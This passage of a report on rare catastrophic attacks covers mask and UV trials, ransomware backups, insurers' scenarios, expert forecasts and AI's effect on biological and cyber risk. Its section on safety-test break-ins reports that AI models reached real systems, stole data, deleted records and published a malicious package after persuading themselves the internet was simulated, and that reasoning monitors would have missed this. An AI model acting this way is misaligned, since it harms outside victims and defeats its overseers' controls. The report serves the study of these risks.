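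Infections caught outside work could hide part of the benefit of N95s over medical masks. Suppose that without protection, half of all infections would happen at home, and that a medical mask prevents 50 percent of infections at work while an N95 prevents 80 percent. Staff with N95s would have only 20 percent fewer total infections than staff with medical masks, and a small trial could easily miss that difference.

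The effects look much larger in studies of SARS, a disease that hospital staff caught mostly at work. *How efficient are facial masks against COVID-19?* cites a meta-analysis in which the odds of infection were 87 percent lower with masks and 88 percent lower with respirators. But these studies were observational, and people who wore masks were probably more careful in other ways.

### Trials of cleaner air

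Ultraviolet lamps can inactivate germs floating in a room. *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care* reports a randomized trial of lamps in the common areas of homes for older people. The main analysis compared infection rates within each period of the study and found no significant difference. A second analysis of the whole study found 12.2 percent fewer infections, or about one fewer every three weeks. The second result is encouraging but weak evidence, because it wasn't the main test. The lamps also did nothing about infections in residents' own rooms.

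*The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections* (Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues, 2026), a Danish trial, provides little evidence either way. It studied 12 care homes with 635 residents for six months. Ten homes had no far-UVC lamps, one had them in common rooms, and one had them in both common rooms and residents' rooms. With only one home in each treatment group, a single bad outbreak could reverse the result. The homes also weren't randomized, and one of the researchers works for a company that makes the lamps.

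A French trial should be more informative. According to *Efficacy of ultraviolet germicidal irradiation (UVGI) devices*, the researchers installed 848 lamps in 12 nursing homes. Each home had working lamps for one winter and dummy lamps for another. Hidden filters blocked the ultraviolet light in the dummy lamps, so neither staff nor residents could tell which they had. The second winter ended in April 2026, and the published protocol contains no results.

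Even a real 12 percent effect would be far too small to stop a fast epidemic. If cleaner air cut transmission by that much everywhere, a disease with an $R$ of 3 would still have an $R$ of about 2.6, though one with an $R$ of 1.1 would die out. Masks could do much more if everyone wore them. If a mask stopped half the virus a patient breathes out and half of what others breathe in, only a quarter would get through, and $R$ could fall from 3 to 0.75. This estimate, which no trial has come close to testing, assumes that infections fall in proportion to the amount of virus and that people also wear masks at home, where many infections happen.

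### Backups and segmentation against ransomware

There don't seem to be any randomized trials of backups or network segmentation, so the evidence comes mostly from surveys and demonstrations by companies that sell security products. In 2024, Sophos surveyed 2,974 organizations that ransomware had hit in the previous year. Attackers had tried to damage the backups in 94 percent of cases, and 57 percent of those attempts succeeded. The median recovery cost was $3 million when attackers had damaged the backups and $375,000 when they hadn't.

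That eightfold difference is probably larger than the true effect of having safe backups, because attackers who can reach the backups are likely to be more skilled and to have done more damage elsewhere in the network. But the survey shows that attackers target backups, so a backup connected to the network it protects can fail in the same attack. Maersk's recovery from NotPetya depended on a server that happened to be disconnected.

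In 2022, the security company Illumio paid the testing firm Bishop Fox to simulate ransomware attacks. With Illumio's segmentation product added to detection software, defenders stopped the attack in 10 minutes, almost four times faster than with detection software alone. However, the test network was small, and Illumio had a financial interest in the result. An attacker with an administrator's password might also be able to open every section of a real network.

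### Resilience programs proposed in 2026

The Belfer Center's *Deterrence by Resilience*, published in August 2026, argues that threatening to punish attackers, or trying to convince them that they will fail, is increasingly insufficient to protect the United States from biological attacks that AI makes easier. It proposes that the country also be able to detect and contain an outbreak so quickly that an attacker would expect to gain little from starting one.

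Several of the proposals would limit the damage in the worst case. Laboratories would test wastewater across the country for new pathogens, and a trust fund would release emergency money automatically. Companies would agree in advance to make their laboratories, computers and factories available in a crisis, as U.S. airlines already do with their aircraft. Hospitals would keep clinical trials ready to start, and the government would invest in protective equipment and prototype vaccines.

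But six of the 22 main recommendations are preventive, including safety tests for AI models and screening of DNA orders. A RAND report from the same month, *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026), relies even more on prevention. Its nine measures are meant to restrict access to information and materials, detect misuse and deter attackers. It also presents public health preparedness as a form of deterrence.

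Deterrence is a weak reason to prepare for an attacker who wants to kill as many people as possible but would settle for fewer. Vaccines and respirators would still save lives in such an attack.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect very capable AI models to remain widely available, so they don't want society to depend only on making models behave well or keeping them from dangerous people. They call resilience the most neglected part of the defense against AI risks and want it to become central. The essay announces STABL, a new research organization that will study how to improve resilience.

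Funding for resilience is growing. Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, reports that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to "societal resilience in the age of AI". The foundation announced a commitment of the same size in October 2025 that also covered medical research, so the amount for resilience may be much smaller. A lack of funding is also not enough by itself to justify spending more, since some measures get little money because they don't work well.

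The case for capping the worst outcome may be strongest in biology. Kaelber writes that AI tools already help moderately skilled people alter viruses to evade existing drugs, though he thinks being able to stop pandemics of known viruses is still the most important defense. A respirator filters out particles regardless of which virus they carry. However, Scharfman and Strahle (2026), in *Biosecurity Strategy*, point out that physical defenses can't grow as quickly as AI improves. Factories can't make billions of respirators in the first weeks of an epidemic, so most of this protection has to be in place beforehand.

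### Cost, neglect and adaptation

Arnold and Mauroni (2026), in *Possible Is Not Plausible*, object that nightmare scenarios dominate policy on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Focusing on such scenarios, like treating ruin as infinitely bad, can let a merely possible disaster justify almost any spending. The Dutch partly avoid this problem by estimating how likely each flood is. Such estimates are harder to make for engineered pandemics, because nobody has even a hundred years of relevant data.

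Protection against extremes is expensive even when the estimates are good. The Dutch government's Delta Programme expects its measures to cost about €38 billion between 2015 and 2050, €9 billion over budget. In September 2026, the official in charge of the program said the country must at least double its spending on water, from about 1 percent of GDP, according to DutchNews' *Netherlands must double water spending, delta commissioner warns* (2026). That spending covers fresh water and adaptation to climate change as well as flood defenses.

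Dutch dike strengthening is behind schedule. In a 2026 letter to parliament, *Brief van de Minister van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat*, the infrastructure minister reported that after ten years of work, 230 of the 1,400 kilometers of dike that needed strengthening met the standard. Finishing by 2050 would require strengthening about 49 kilometers a year, more than twice the pace so far.

Defenses against rare disasters are easy to neglect because nothing seems to go wrong for years. Dutch dikes sink and the sea rises, so the probability of a flood increases between reinforcements, which is why the law requires regular inspections. Stockpiles often have no such requirement. The United States distributed about 85 million N95 respirators from its national stockpile during the 2009 influenza pandemic, and officials had not replaced most of them when Covid-19 arrived.

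Small events can also make a cap look better than it is. Restoring one office from a backup doesn't show that a company could restore 50,000 computers at once, especially if the staff need those computers to coordinate the work. Attackers also adapt, as ransomware gangs did when they began to target backups. Backups don't protect against gangs that only threaten to publish stolen data. An attacker who expected good masks and ventilation might choose a pathogen that spreads through food or insects. Masks and ventilation would still help the defender if those pathogens were harder to use or spread more slowly.

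Money for rare disasters could often save more lives elsewhere. The Dutch minister made this argument about spending within flood protection when he proposed relaxing the standards for some dikes. He said needlessly strict standards take money from dikes that urgently need work. On one stretch of the island of Terschelling, the maximum allowed chance of flooding would rise from 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 100 a year, because people there have a better chance of reaching safety than the original calculation assumed.

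### A budget with two best choices

Suppose a country loses 1,000 people a year to ordinary attacks. It also faces a 0.1 percent chance each year of a catastrophic attack that would kill 200,000 people, which counts as ruin here. The government has $100 million a year for defense and can spend it on screening, on respirators and clean air, or on both.

Spending the whole budget on screening would prevent 60 percent of deaths from ordinary attacks and 10 percent of catastrophic attacks. Spending it all on respirators and clean air would do nothing about ordinary attacks, but would limit 80 percent of catastrophic ones to 20,000 deaths each. Half the money buys more than half the benefit of either option, because governments fund the most useful projects first. If the budget were split evenly, screening would prevent 45 percent of deaths from ordinary attacks and 5 percent of catastrophic attacks,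 while respirators and clean air would limit 60 percent of the remaining catastrophic attacks to 20,000 deaths each.

| Spending | Expected deaths per year | Chance of ruin per year | Chance of ruin in 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,200 | 0.100% | 4.9% |
| All on screening | 580 | 0.090% | 4.4% |
| Half on each | 637 | 0.038% | 1.9% |
| All on respirators and clean air | 1,056 | 0.020% | 1.0% |

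Spending all the money on screening gives the fewest expected deaths, while spending it all on respirators and clean air gives the lowest chance of ruin. An even split adds 57 expected deaths a year compared with screening alone but cuts the chance of ruin by more than half. Moving the rest of the money out of screening adds another 419 expected deaths a year and reduces the chance of ruin by much less.

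As before, a government can combine the two measures by assigning ruin an extra loss beyond the immediate deaths. Screening alone is the best of these options if that loss is equivalent to fewer than about 110,000 deaths, and respirators and clean air alone are best if it is more than about 2.3 million. The even split is best between those figures, so people whose estimates of the loss differ twentyfold could still agree on the budget.

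They would also have to agree on how well the cap works, which is harder to test. Suppose that spending half the budget on respirators and clean air capped only 10 percent of catastrophic attacks instead of 60 percent. The even split would then lead to 143 more expected deaths a year than screening alone, and the yearly chance of ruin would be 0.086 percent, hardly lower than the 0.090 percent with screening alone.

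## Disaster scenarios and expert forecasts

No known cyberattack has cost $1 trillion, and no terrorist is known to have started an epidemic that killed 100,000 people. Clauset and Woodard could base their terrorism forecast on thousands of deadly attacks, but an insurer deciding how much money to hold in reserve, or a government deciding how many respirators to buy, has no such record for disasters of this size. They rely instead on scenarios and forecasts. Insurers describe a disaster in detail and calculate what it would cost. Researchers ask specialists and skilled forecasters how likely such a disaster is, and usually report the median answer.

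### Insurers' scenarios for cyberattacks

Lloyd's of London handles more than a fifth of the world's cyber insurance and has published several scenarios, including the American blackout described earlier. In 2017 it estimated that an extreme failure at a cloud computing provider would cost $53 billion, with a range from $15 billion to $121 billion. In the largest scenario, from Lloyd's (2023), an attack on a major payment system costs the world $3.5 trillion over five years.

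The $3.5 trillion is the average loss across three versions of the attack, weighted by their probabilities. The middle loss in the table is derived from it.

| Version | Loss over five years | Chance within five years | Loss × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | $2.2 trillion | 3.32% | $73 billion |
| Severe | about $9 trillion | 0.50% | about $45 billion |
| Extreme | $16 trillion | 0.12% | $19 billion |

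The last column adds up to an expected loss of roughly $140 billion, more than half of it from the mildest version. These numbers correspond to a tail exponent of about 1.8, compared with about 0.9 in the studies of companies' losses from malicious incidents. With an exponent of 0.9 and the same overall chance of an attack, the $16 trillion loss would be more than five times as likely. Three points are too few to fit a tail properly, but the comparison shows that even a severe scenario can understate the risk.

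The probabilities are also hard to interpret. Lloyd's calls the mildest version a 1-in-30-year event, which would normally mean a 3.3 percent chance per year, but it gives nearly the same figure for the chance over five years. If the figures are yearly, the expected loss over five years is closer to $700 billion.

### How losses spread between industries

Most of the damage in such a scenario falls on businesses that nobody attacked. Eling, in *The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risks*, estimates it with a method that economists first used for natural disasters. In its simplest form,

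$$q = Aq + c$$

where $c$ is the share of each industry's output that the attack stops directly, $q$ is the total share each industry loses, and $A$ records how much each industry depends on the others. Suppose an attack stops 40 percent of electronic payments. If every 10 percent drop in payments costs shops 5 percent of their sales, and every 10 percent drop in sales reduces payments by another 1 percent, then payments end up 42 percent lower and sales 21 percent lower.

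Eling's version also includes how fast each industry recovers. If recovery takes twice as long, the total loss roughly doubles. Mainly for this reason, his estimate for an attack on American hospitals ranges from $6.2 billion to $62.1 billion. The upper figure is the largest loss in his six scenarios, about 0.3 percent of American GDP. In his model, a failure at a major cloud provider would cost the United States at most $1.3 billion, about a fortieth of the $53 billion in the 2017 scenario. Differences in the area covered and the assumed length of the outage could explain much of that gap.

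The method treats the links between industries as fixed. This can overstate losses, because shops can go back to taking cash, or understate them, because a business that closes for a month may never reopen. *Counting the economic cost*, from Lloyd's, adds up losses country by country and projects a full recovery by the third year. Even its $16 trillion version amounts to about 3 percent of the world's output over five years. These scenarios describe severe losses rather than ruin, which insurers have little reason to model because nobody would be left to pay claims.

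Johansmeyer finds the predictions hard to believe and objects that they depend almost entirely on extrapolation because the historical record is so thin. The costliest past cyber loss he lists was $73 billion, and the Lloyd's average is 48 times that. The Record's *Lloyd’s of London finds hypothetical cyberattack could cost world economy $3.5 trillion* reports that Lloyd's itself describes attacks that "have never been seen". The article also says most payment companies run their own software with few parts in common, so a single attack would have to be extremely sophisticated to disrupt them all.

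The objection is stronger against the probabilities than against the losses. Experts can check whether one intrusion could stop a payment system and what a week without payments would cost, but nobody can check whether the chance of such an attack is 3 percent or 0.3 percent, a difference that changes the expected loss tenfold.

### Forecasts of human-caused epidemics

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records for *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (July 2025). It asked them to estimate the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, and how that probability would change if large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, reached certain abilities.

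| Condition | Median expert forecast for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of nonexperts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The experts judged that the safeguards would remove about 90% of the risk added by many people being able to make influenza virus. Both kinds of safeguard block attacks but would not limit an epidemic that had already started.

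Most participants thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030. The institute and the research group SecureBio ran the test and found that OpenAI's o3 model had already matched them by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' forecast had therefore risen to 1.5 percent.

A later survey did not show that increase. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people a slightly broader question about 2028 that also counted outbreaks causing $1 trillion in damage. The median forecast was again 0.3 percent. The new participants may have been less worried to begin with, or the first group may have overestimated how much the virology test mattered. When the condition comes true, people may also raise their forecasts less than they said they would.

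The second survey mainly tested whether forecasters could predict the results of a laboratory trial. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. One group had only the internet, and the other also had AI models from the summer of 2025. The median forecast was that 12 percent of the internet-only group and 27 percent of the AI group would complete the three core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6 and 5.2 percent, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Virologists made the least accurate forecasts, at 30 and 40 percent.

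Of the 65 people who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their forecast of a large outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2 percent. Forecasters had underestimated how well AI would do on a written test and overestimated how much it would help beginners in a laboratory. Correcting only the first error would have made them too pessimistic about the trial. But the trial used models that are now more than a year old, and the forecasters said a fivefold improvement from AI in a future trial would raise their outbreak forecast to 0.7 percent.

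An epidemic that kills 100,000 people is far from ruin, so these surveys provide little information about the largest outcomes. Righetti, who also co-wrote the 2025 survey, estimates that an attack that became an epidemic would kill about 2.5 million people, with a 90 percent chance of a toll between 100,000 and 10 million and about a 5 percent chance of a higher one. If tolls above 10 million followed Cirillo and Taleb's tail up to the size of the world population, they would add about 16 million deaths to the average epidemic, and most of the expected harm would come from the part of the estimate with the least evidence.

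### From catastrophe to extinction

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 covered larger disasters. Over four months, 169 people forecast and debated threats to humanity. Some were specialists and the rest were superforecasters, generalists who had done unusually well at predicting events a year or two ahead. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10 percent of the world's people within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the median forecasts for the period up to 2100.

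| | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinctions per 100 catastrophes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 20% | 6% | 30 |
| Superforecasters | 9% | 1% | 11 |

The last column divides one median by another, so it is only a rough guide to how far each group thought something would stop a catastrophe from getting worse. Extinction means ten times as many deaths as killing a tenth of humanity. If damage followed a power law all the way up, 24 of every 100 catastrophes would end in extinction using the exponent for epidemics (0.62), and 16 using the exponent for wars (0.8). The specialists' figure is above both of these and the superforecasters' is only slightly below them, so neither group seems to have thought that catastrophes in general would stop well short of extinction.

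The Forecasting Research Institute also reports superforecasters' median forecasts for individual causes: nuclear war (4 percent for catastrophe and 0.074 percent for extinction), engineered pathogens (0.8 and 0.01 percent) and AI (2.13 and 0.38 percent). By these figures, about 1 in 54 nuclear catastrophes and 1 in 80 engineered pandemics would end in extinction, compared with about 1 in 6 AI catastrophes. Superforecasters apparently expected people in remote places to survive a war or a disease, but were much less confident that anything would protect those people from AI. This judgment about the cap could not have come from records of past disasters.

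Specialists and superforecasters disagreed most about AI and very little about natural pathogens, which have a long historical record. Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* gives median forecasts for a catastrophe caused by a natural pathogen of 0.85 percent among specialists and 1 percent among superforecasters.

### Forecasts of harm from AI in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a May and June 2026 survey of experts that comes close to separating typical cases from extreme ones. The survey covered a slow scenario, in which AI remains a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030.

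| Median expert forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion | 1.5 |
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12 |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

A catastrophe again means the death of more than 10 percent of humanity. The experts expected rapid AI progress to increase ordinary cybercrime losses by half and the chance of catastrophe at least fivefold. This pattern would fit AI shifting the offense-defense balance much more for catastrophic attacks than for typical ones. The evidence is only suggestive, because the catastrophes could have causes other than cyberattacks. Some forecasters expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws before a catastrophe occurred.

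The same experts gave a 62 percent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. A toll of 800 million deaths is 16 million times larger than 50, yet the experts consider it only about 20 to 100 times less likely. A single power law fitted to these forecasts would have an exponent between about 0.2 and 0.3, which is a heavier tail than any measured for wars, epidemics or cyberattacks. Either the experts see an AI catastrophe as a separate kind of event rather than a very large accident, or their estimates for the rarer event are much too high.

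### Small probabilities

There is good evidence that people handle small probabilities badly. Morris (2023) explains in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT* that they tend to treat a very unlikely event as impossible until someone asks about it, and then to overestimate it. The wording of the question can matter even more. In a survey of 912 college graduates, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5 percent. When researchers gave the same group examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X", the median was 1 in 15 million, about 750,000 times lower.

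Specialists and superforecasters are more used to probabilities, so the wording probably affects them less. But if it changed their answers by even a factor of 100, the tournament's 1 percent forecast for extinction could have been 1 in 10,000. In the Rodriguez and Harris (2024) interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the institute's research director says that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains".

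Vague words are a poor substitute for numbers in forecasts. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum cites research which found that replacing numbers with phrases made geopolitical forecasts less accurate, and that the benefit of precise numbers was especially large for very rare events. However, researchers can check geopolitical forecasts against many outcomes, which is impossible for forecasts of extinction.

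Forecasts also depend on which events a question counts. In late 2025, the crowd in the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* gave a 7 percent chance that human bioengineering would cause a major biological event before 2030. That is about 1.8 percent a year, six times the median in the surveys of human-caused outbreaks, but the RAND question also counts diseases of animals and plants.

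### Disagreement and lack of feedback

The tournament offered money for persuasive arguments, but the specialists and superforecasters did not change each other's views much (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*). Karger and colleagues suspect that people looked for evidence that confirmed their beliefs, since nobody would soon prove them wrong. The choice of participants may also have mattered, because about 42 percent of the specialists, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated human extinction as a priority.

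The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people with opposing views on AI. The concerned group's median chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20 percent, and the skeptics' was 0.12 percent. They looked for questions with answers by 2030 that would settle the dispute, but expected even the best one to close the gap by only about one percentage point. The groups differed much less over 1,000 years, so much of their dispute was about how soon AI would become dangerous. Over that period, the concerned group gave a 40 percent chance of a broader set of terrible outcomes from AI, and the skeptics gave 30 percent.

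The tournament's participants have a poor record of forecasting AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checked the 38 questions whose answers were known by 2025. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad that July, which specialists had given a probability of 8.6 percent and superforecasters 2.3 percent. Across four measures of AI progress, specialists had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6 percent and superforecasters 9.7 percent. These results are a reason to distrust low estimates of extinction risk that depend on slow AI progress, but they don't show that the higher estimates are right. The same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology, and those with the most accurate short-term forecasts were no more or less worried about long-term risks than the others.

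Individual forecasters also did no better than a simple rule that assumed nothing would change. That rule is nearly always right about rare disasters, but it gives no warning of the year when one happens. Forecasts of epidemics will also take a long time to check against outcomes. If the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic is 0.3 percent, the chance of ten years without one is 97 percent. If the yearly risk is 1.5 percent, the chance is still 86 percent. It would take about 250 years without an epidemic to favor the lower figure by 20 to 1, and the risk would almost certainly change long before then.

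## New kinds of attack: evidence from AI tests and incidents

Forecasters can allow for attacks that nobody has tried yet, but a curve fitted to past attacks describes only the attackers, weapons and targets that produced the data. The exponent of about 1.4 for terrorism comes mostly from bombings and shootings, and it may keep predicting well for as long as terrorists use bombs and guns. If AI gives them other means of attack, the old data won't show whether the exponent still applies.

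### What AI could change in the formulas

In the earlier example with an exponent of 1.4, blocking still lets 5,000 attacks succeed, and there is a 27 percent chance that at least one kills more than 10,000 people. AI could raise that chance in several ways.

| Change | Successful attacks | Median deaths per attack | Chance of at least one attack above 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,000 | 16 | 27% |
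| Twice as many attempts | 10,000 | 16 | 47% |
| Every attack kills twice as many people | 5,000 | 33 | 57% |
| The exponent falls to 1.2 | 5,000 | 18 | 72% |
| Five attacks of a new kind, each with a 10% chance of killing more than 10,000 | 5,005 | 16 | 57% |

Doubling the number of attempts doubles the expected number of attacks above 10,000 deaths. Doubling the deaths per attack multiplies it by $2^{1.4}$, or about 2.6. With any exponent above 1, making attacks twice as deadly is worse than making them twice as common. Anyone tracking attacks and their death tolls would notice either change quickly. The new kind of attack raises the chance of a catastrophe as much as doubling every death toll does, but it is much harder to notice because it adds only five events to 5,000 and leaves the median unchanged.

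### Viruses designed with AI

In 2025, researchers used an AI model trained on biological data to design the genome of a working virus, which infects bacteria, not people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the first time generative AI had designed anything on the scale of a whole genome.

In August 2026, a Stanford team reported that it had designed a synthetic virus with generative AI. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes this work, or possibly a different stage of similar work, as the first use of generative AI to create an organism not seen in nature. Bettelheim and Owens don't mention what the virus infects, which matters more for public safety than whether it was the first.

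These experiments show that AI can design a working virus. They don't show that it can design one that infects people, spreads among them or does more harm than natural viruses, or that anyone could make it without a skilled laboratory team. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which some models designed pathogens more harmful than the natural versions. But AI-generated biological designs often fail, and people have to test them in a laboratory to find out which work.

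Bengio and colleagues cite one study that found a high potential for misuse in 23 percent of the best-performing biological AI tools, and 61.5 percent of those were fully open source. In another study, only 3 percent of 375 tools had any safeguards. Safety rules at the large AI companies therefore cover only part of the problem.

Bengio and colleagues don't conclude that AI favors offense in biology. Experts disagree about how much the need for equipment, regulated materials and difficult procedures still limits attackers. AI could also help defenders detect new pathogens and develop vaccines and drugs. Direct evidence is scarce partly because studying how well AI helps people make a weapon might break the law or a treaty. Researchers use harmless stand-in tasks instead, and nobody knows whether the results overstate or understate the danger.

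There is also a dispute about whether AI mainly helps beginners or experts, and the answer affects which part of the formula changes. Helping beginners would mostly increase the number of attempts, while helping experts would add few attempts but could make the worst ones deadlier, a change that would be harder to see in any record.

In *Newly created viruses are a warning* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists), Guerra (2026) argues for building several layers of defense before the ability to make such weapons becomes "undeniably advanced". Waiting for stronger evidence is a problem because the most convincing evidence would be a designed virus that spreads among people. But the experiments so far provide no basis for estimating how likely such a virus is.

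### AI and ordinary cyberattacks

In a 2025 analysis for CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, Lohn doesn't conclude whether AI will favor attackers or defenders in cyberspace, but he gives reasons why it could help defenders in typical attacks and attackers in catastrophic ones. AI could do security work that now overwhelms defenders. If it does so reliably, defenders could gain more from it than attackers, because defenders can put delays and obstacles in an intruder's way. But AI could also concentrate too much information or control in a few places that attackers would want to reach, and a company that removes its manual controls may have nothing to fall back on during an attack. A company that made all these changes would have fewer break-ins but could lose more in the worst one.

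In *One does not simply defend agentically* (September 2026), Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argues that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders because their problems are largely technical. An attack either works or doesn't, and automated tools handle such clear results well. Defenders often can't tell whether an action has helped, and they are working on systems that people need. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) explains that a bad patch can cut off a company's remote access, for example. An attacker loses little when an attack fails, but a failed defensive action can cause the outage the defender feared. Someone therefore has to weigh each action before the AI takes it, which slows the defense down.

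By contrast, the same article reports that software makers had released patches at record rates since June, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) reports that by November, large companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and programmers had patched more than 1,000 in one month in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that most servers use. AI models find many of these flaws. NCSC New Zealand's *A new frontier in artificial intelligence* reports that one model, Claude Mythos Preview, has found thousands of serious flaws, and warns that attackers will be able to use the same ability.

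The number of patches is hard to interpret because nobody knows how many flaws remain in the Linux kernel. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, an attacker's expected number of usable flaws depends on the share that defenders have repaired. Repairing 1,000 flaws would make 91 percent of an attacker's discoveries useless if the system had 1,100 flaws, but only 0.1 percent if it had a million.

On November 24, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), which gives no figure. The attackers use software that lets AI models carry out much of an attack by themselves, quickly, cheaply and without breaks. Criminals and state-sponsored groups both use the most popular of these programs, Artex, which was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission in October.

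Most of what the NCSC described is reassuring about typical attacks. The programs exploit weaknesses that defenders already knew about, they are easy to detect, and standard security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. It warned that future versions could be stealthier. Three weeks earlier, it had seen no rise in exploitation to match the number of newly found flaws. The two findings are consistent because the attackers seem to be using old weaknesses instead of the new ones.

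On December 1, the NCSC reported that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), one with no deliberately planted flaw. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) quotes the agency as calling this "a significant step up in cyber capability". The NCSC's own post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), says that such progress changes the calculation of risk for every organization. The test shows that these models can break into a difficult system. It doesn't show how much damage a break-in could do, or whether anyone who wants to do damage has access to the models.

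In its annual review, the NCSC expects the "structural advantage" to stay with defenders, who own their systems and can monitor and change them, but adds that this advantage "is not a given". That is compatible with Chismon's argument if attackers are ahead only for now, but both views concern the typical case. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) says AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want and highly likely to let them work faster, more efficiently and on a larger scale. In the formulas, this mostly means more attempts and a higher success rate. The NCSC had earlier forecast that AI tools would let a wider range of attackers break into systems by 2027. If even a few of the newcomers want destruction, the tail could change while the typical attack stays the same.

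### Break-ins during safety tests

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that nobody had reported an AI system carrying out a complete cyberattack by itself outside the laboratory. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into real organizations' systems during a test in January, but nobody had noticed yet.

Anthropic describes this case and three others in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). The company began searching its old test records in July, after OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped from a test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In each of the four cases, a Claude model was told to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. It was also told that it had no internet access, but it did.

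- Claude Opus 4.7 looked for a fictional company that shared its name with a real one. In four separate runs it attacked the real company, and the damage included stolen user data and deleted records.
- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It later concluded that the company was real, and stopped.
- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used a password or key from one of them to get into a security company's database.
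- The early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it couldn't abort its task.

A single outside company, Irregular, built all four exercises, and a misunderstanding between Irregular and Anthropic about internet access exposed four models over several months. The models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public models, because the test environment was supposed to be sealed. When that isolation failed, there was little else to stop them. Aviation security before September 11 had a similar weakness, with several layers relying on the same wrong assumption.

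Judged by the typical case, the containment worked extremely well. In Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reports that it reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet. Six of them ended in a break-in, or about 1 in 23,500. (The seventh known run, from January, was in a set of records that the first search missed.)

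Several things limited the harm, but the victims' defenses played little part. PyPI's automatic security systems removed the malicious package after about an hour. The models kept to finding the hidden information, worked alone, and didn't try to hide what they had done. The research model stopped by itself, but this may have been luck, because it usually continued the attack when Anthropic reran it from earlier points in the same record. The two affected organizations that Anthropic could initially reach had not detected the break-ins.

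In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had apparently believed they were in a simulation. By September, it had changed its mind about the cause and thought the models' reasoning had been biased toward that conclusion. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then convinced itself that the internet was not real. When researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the environment was not a simulation, the model still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous.

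The company then built a similar test to see how often its models would do something severely harmful. Mythos 5 did so about 80 percent of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 percent of the time. This suggests improvement, but in every harmful case the newer models first wrote that the environment was simulated, which was true this time, so the test can't show what they would do on the real internet.

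Anthropic also checked which of its defenses would have caught the original incidents. Its new monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behavior reliably. But a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning afterward would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning convinced it that nothing was real. The same mistaken belief had overcome the model's own restraint.

Anthropic was assessing its own models, and METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI, is now investigating. Models from Google, OpenAI and Meta also reached real systems during tests, mostly by basic methods such as using exposed passwords.

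### Restraints an AI might lack

Ransomware gangs need victims who can pay, governments fear retaliation, and most terrorists want some people to survive. A misaligned AI, one that pursues aims its developers didn't intend, might have none of these reasons to hold back. It couldn't catch a disease it released. It could run more copies of itself instead of relying on accomplices who might inform on it. It might also act faster than people can respond.

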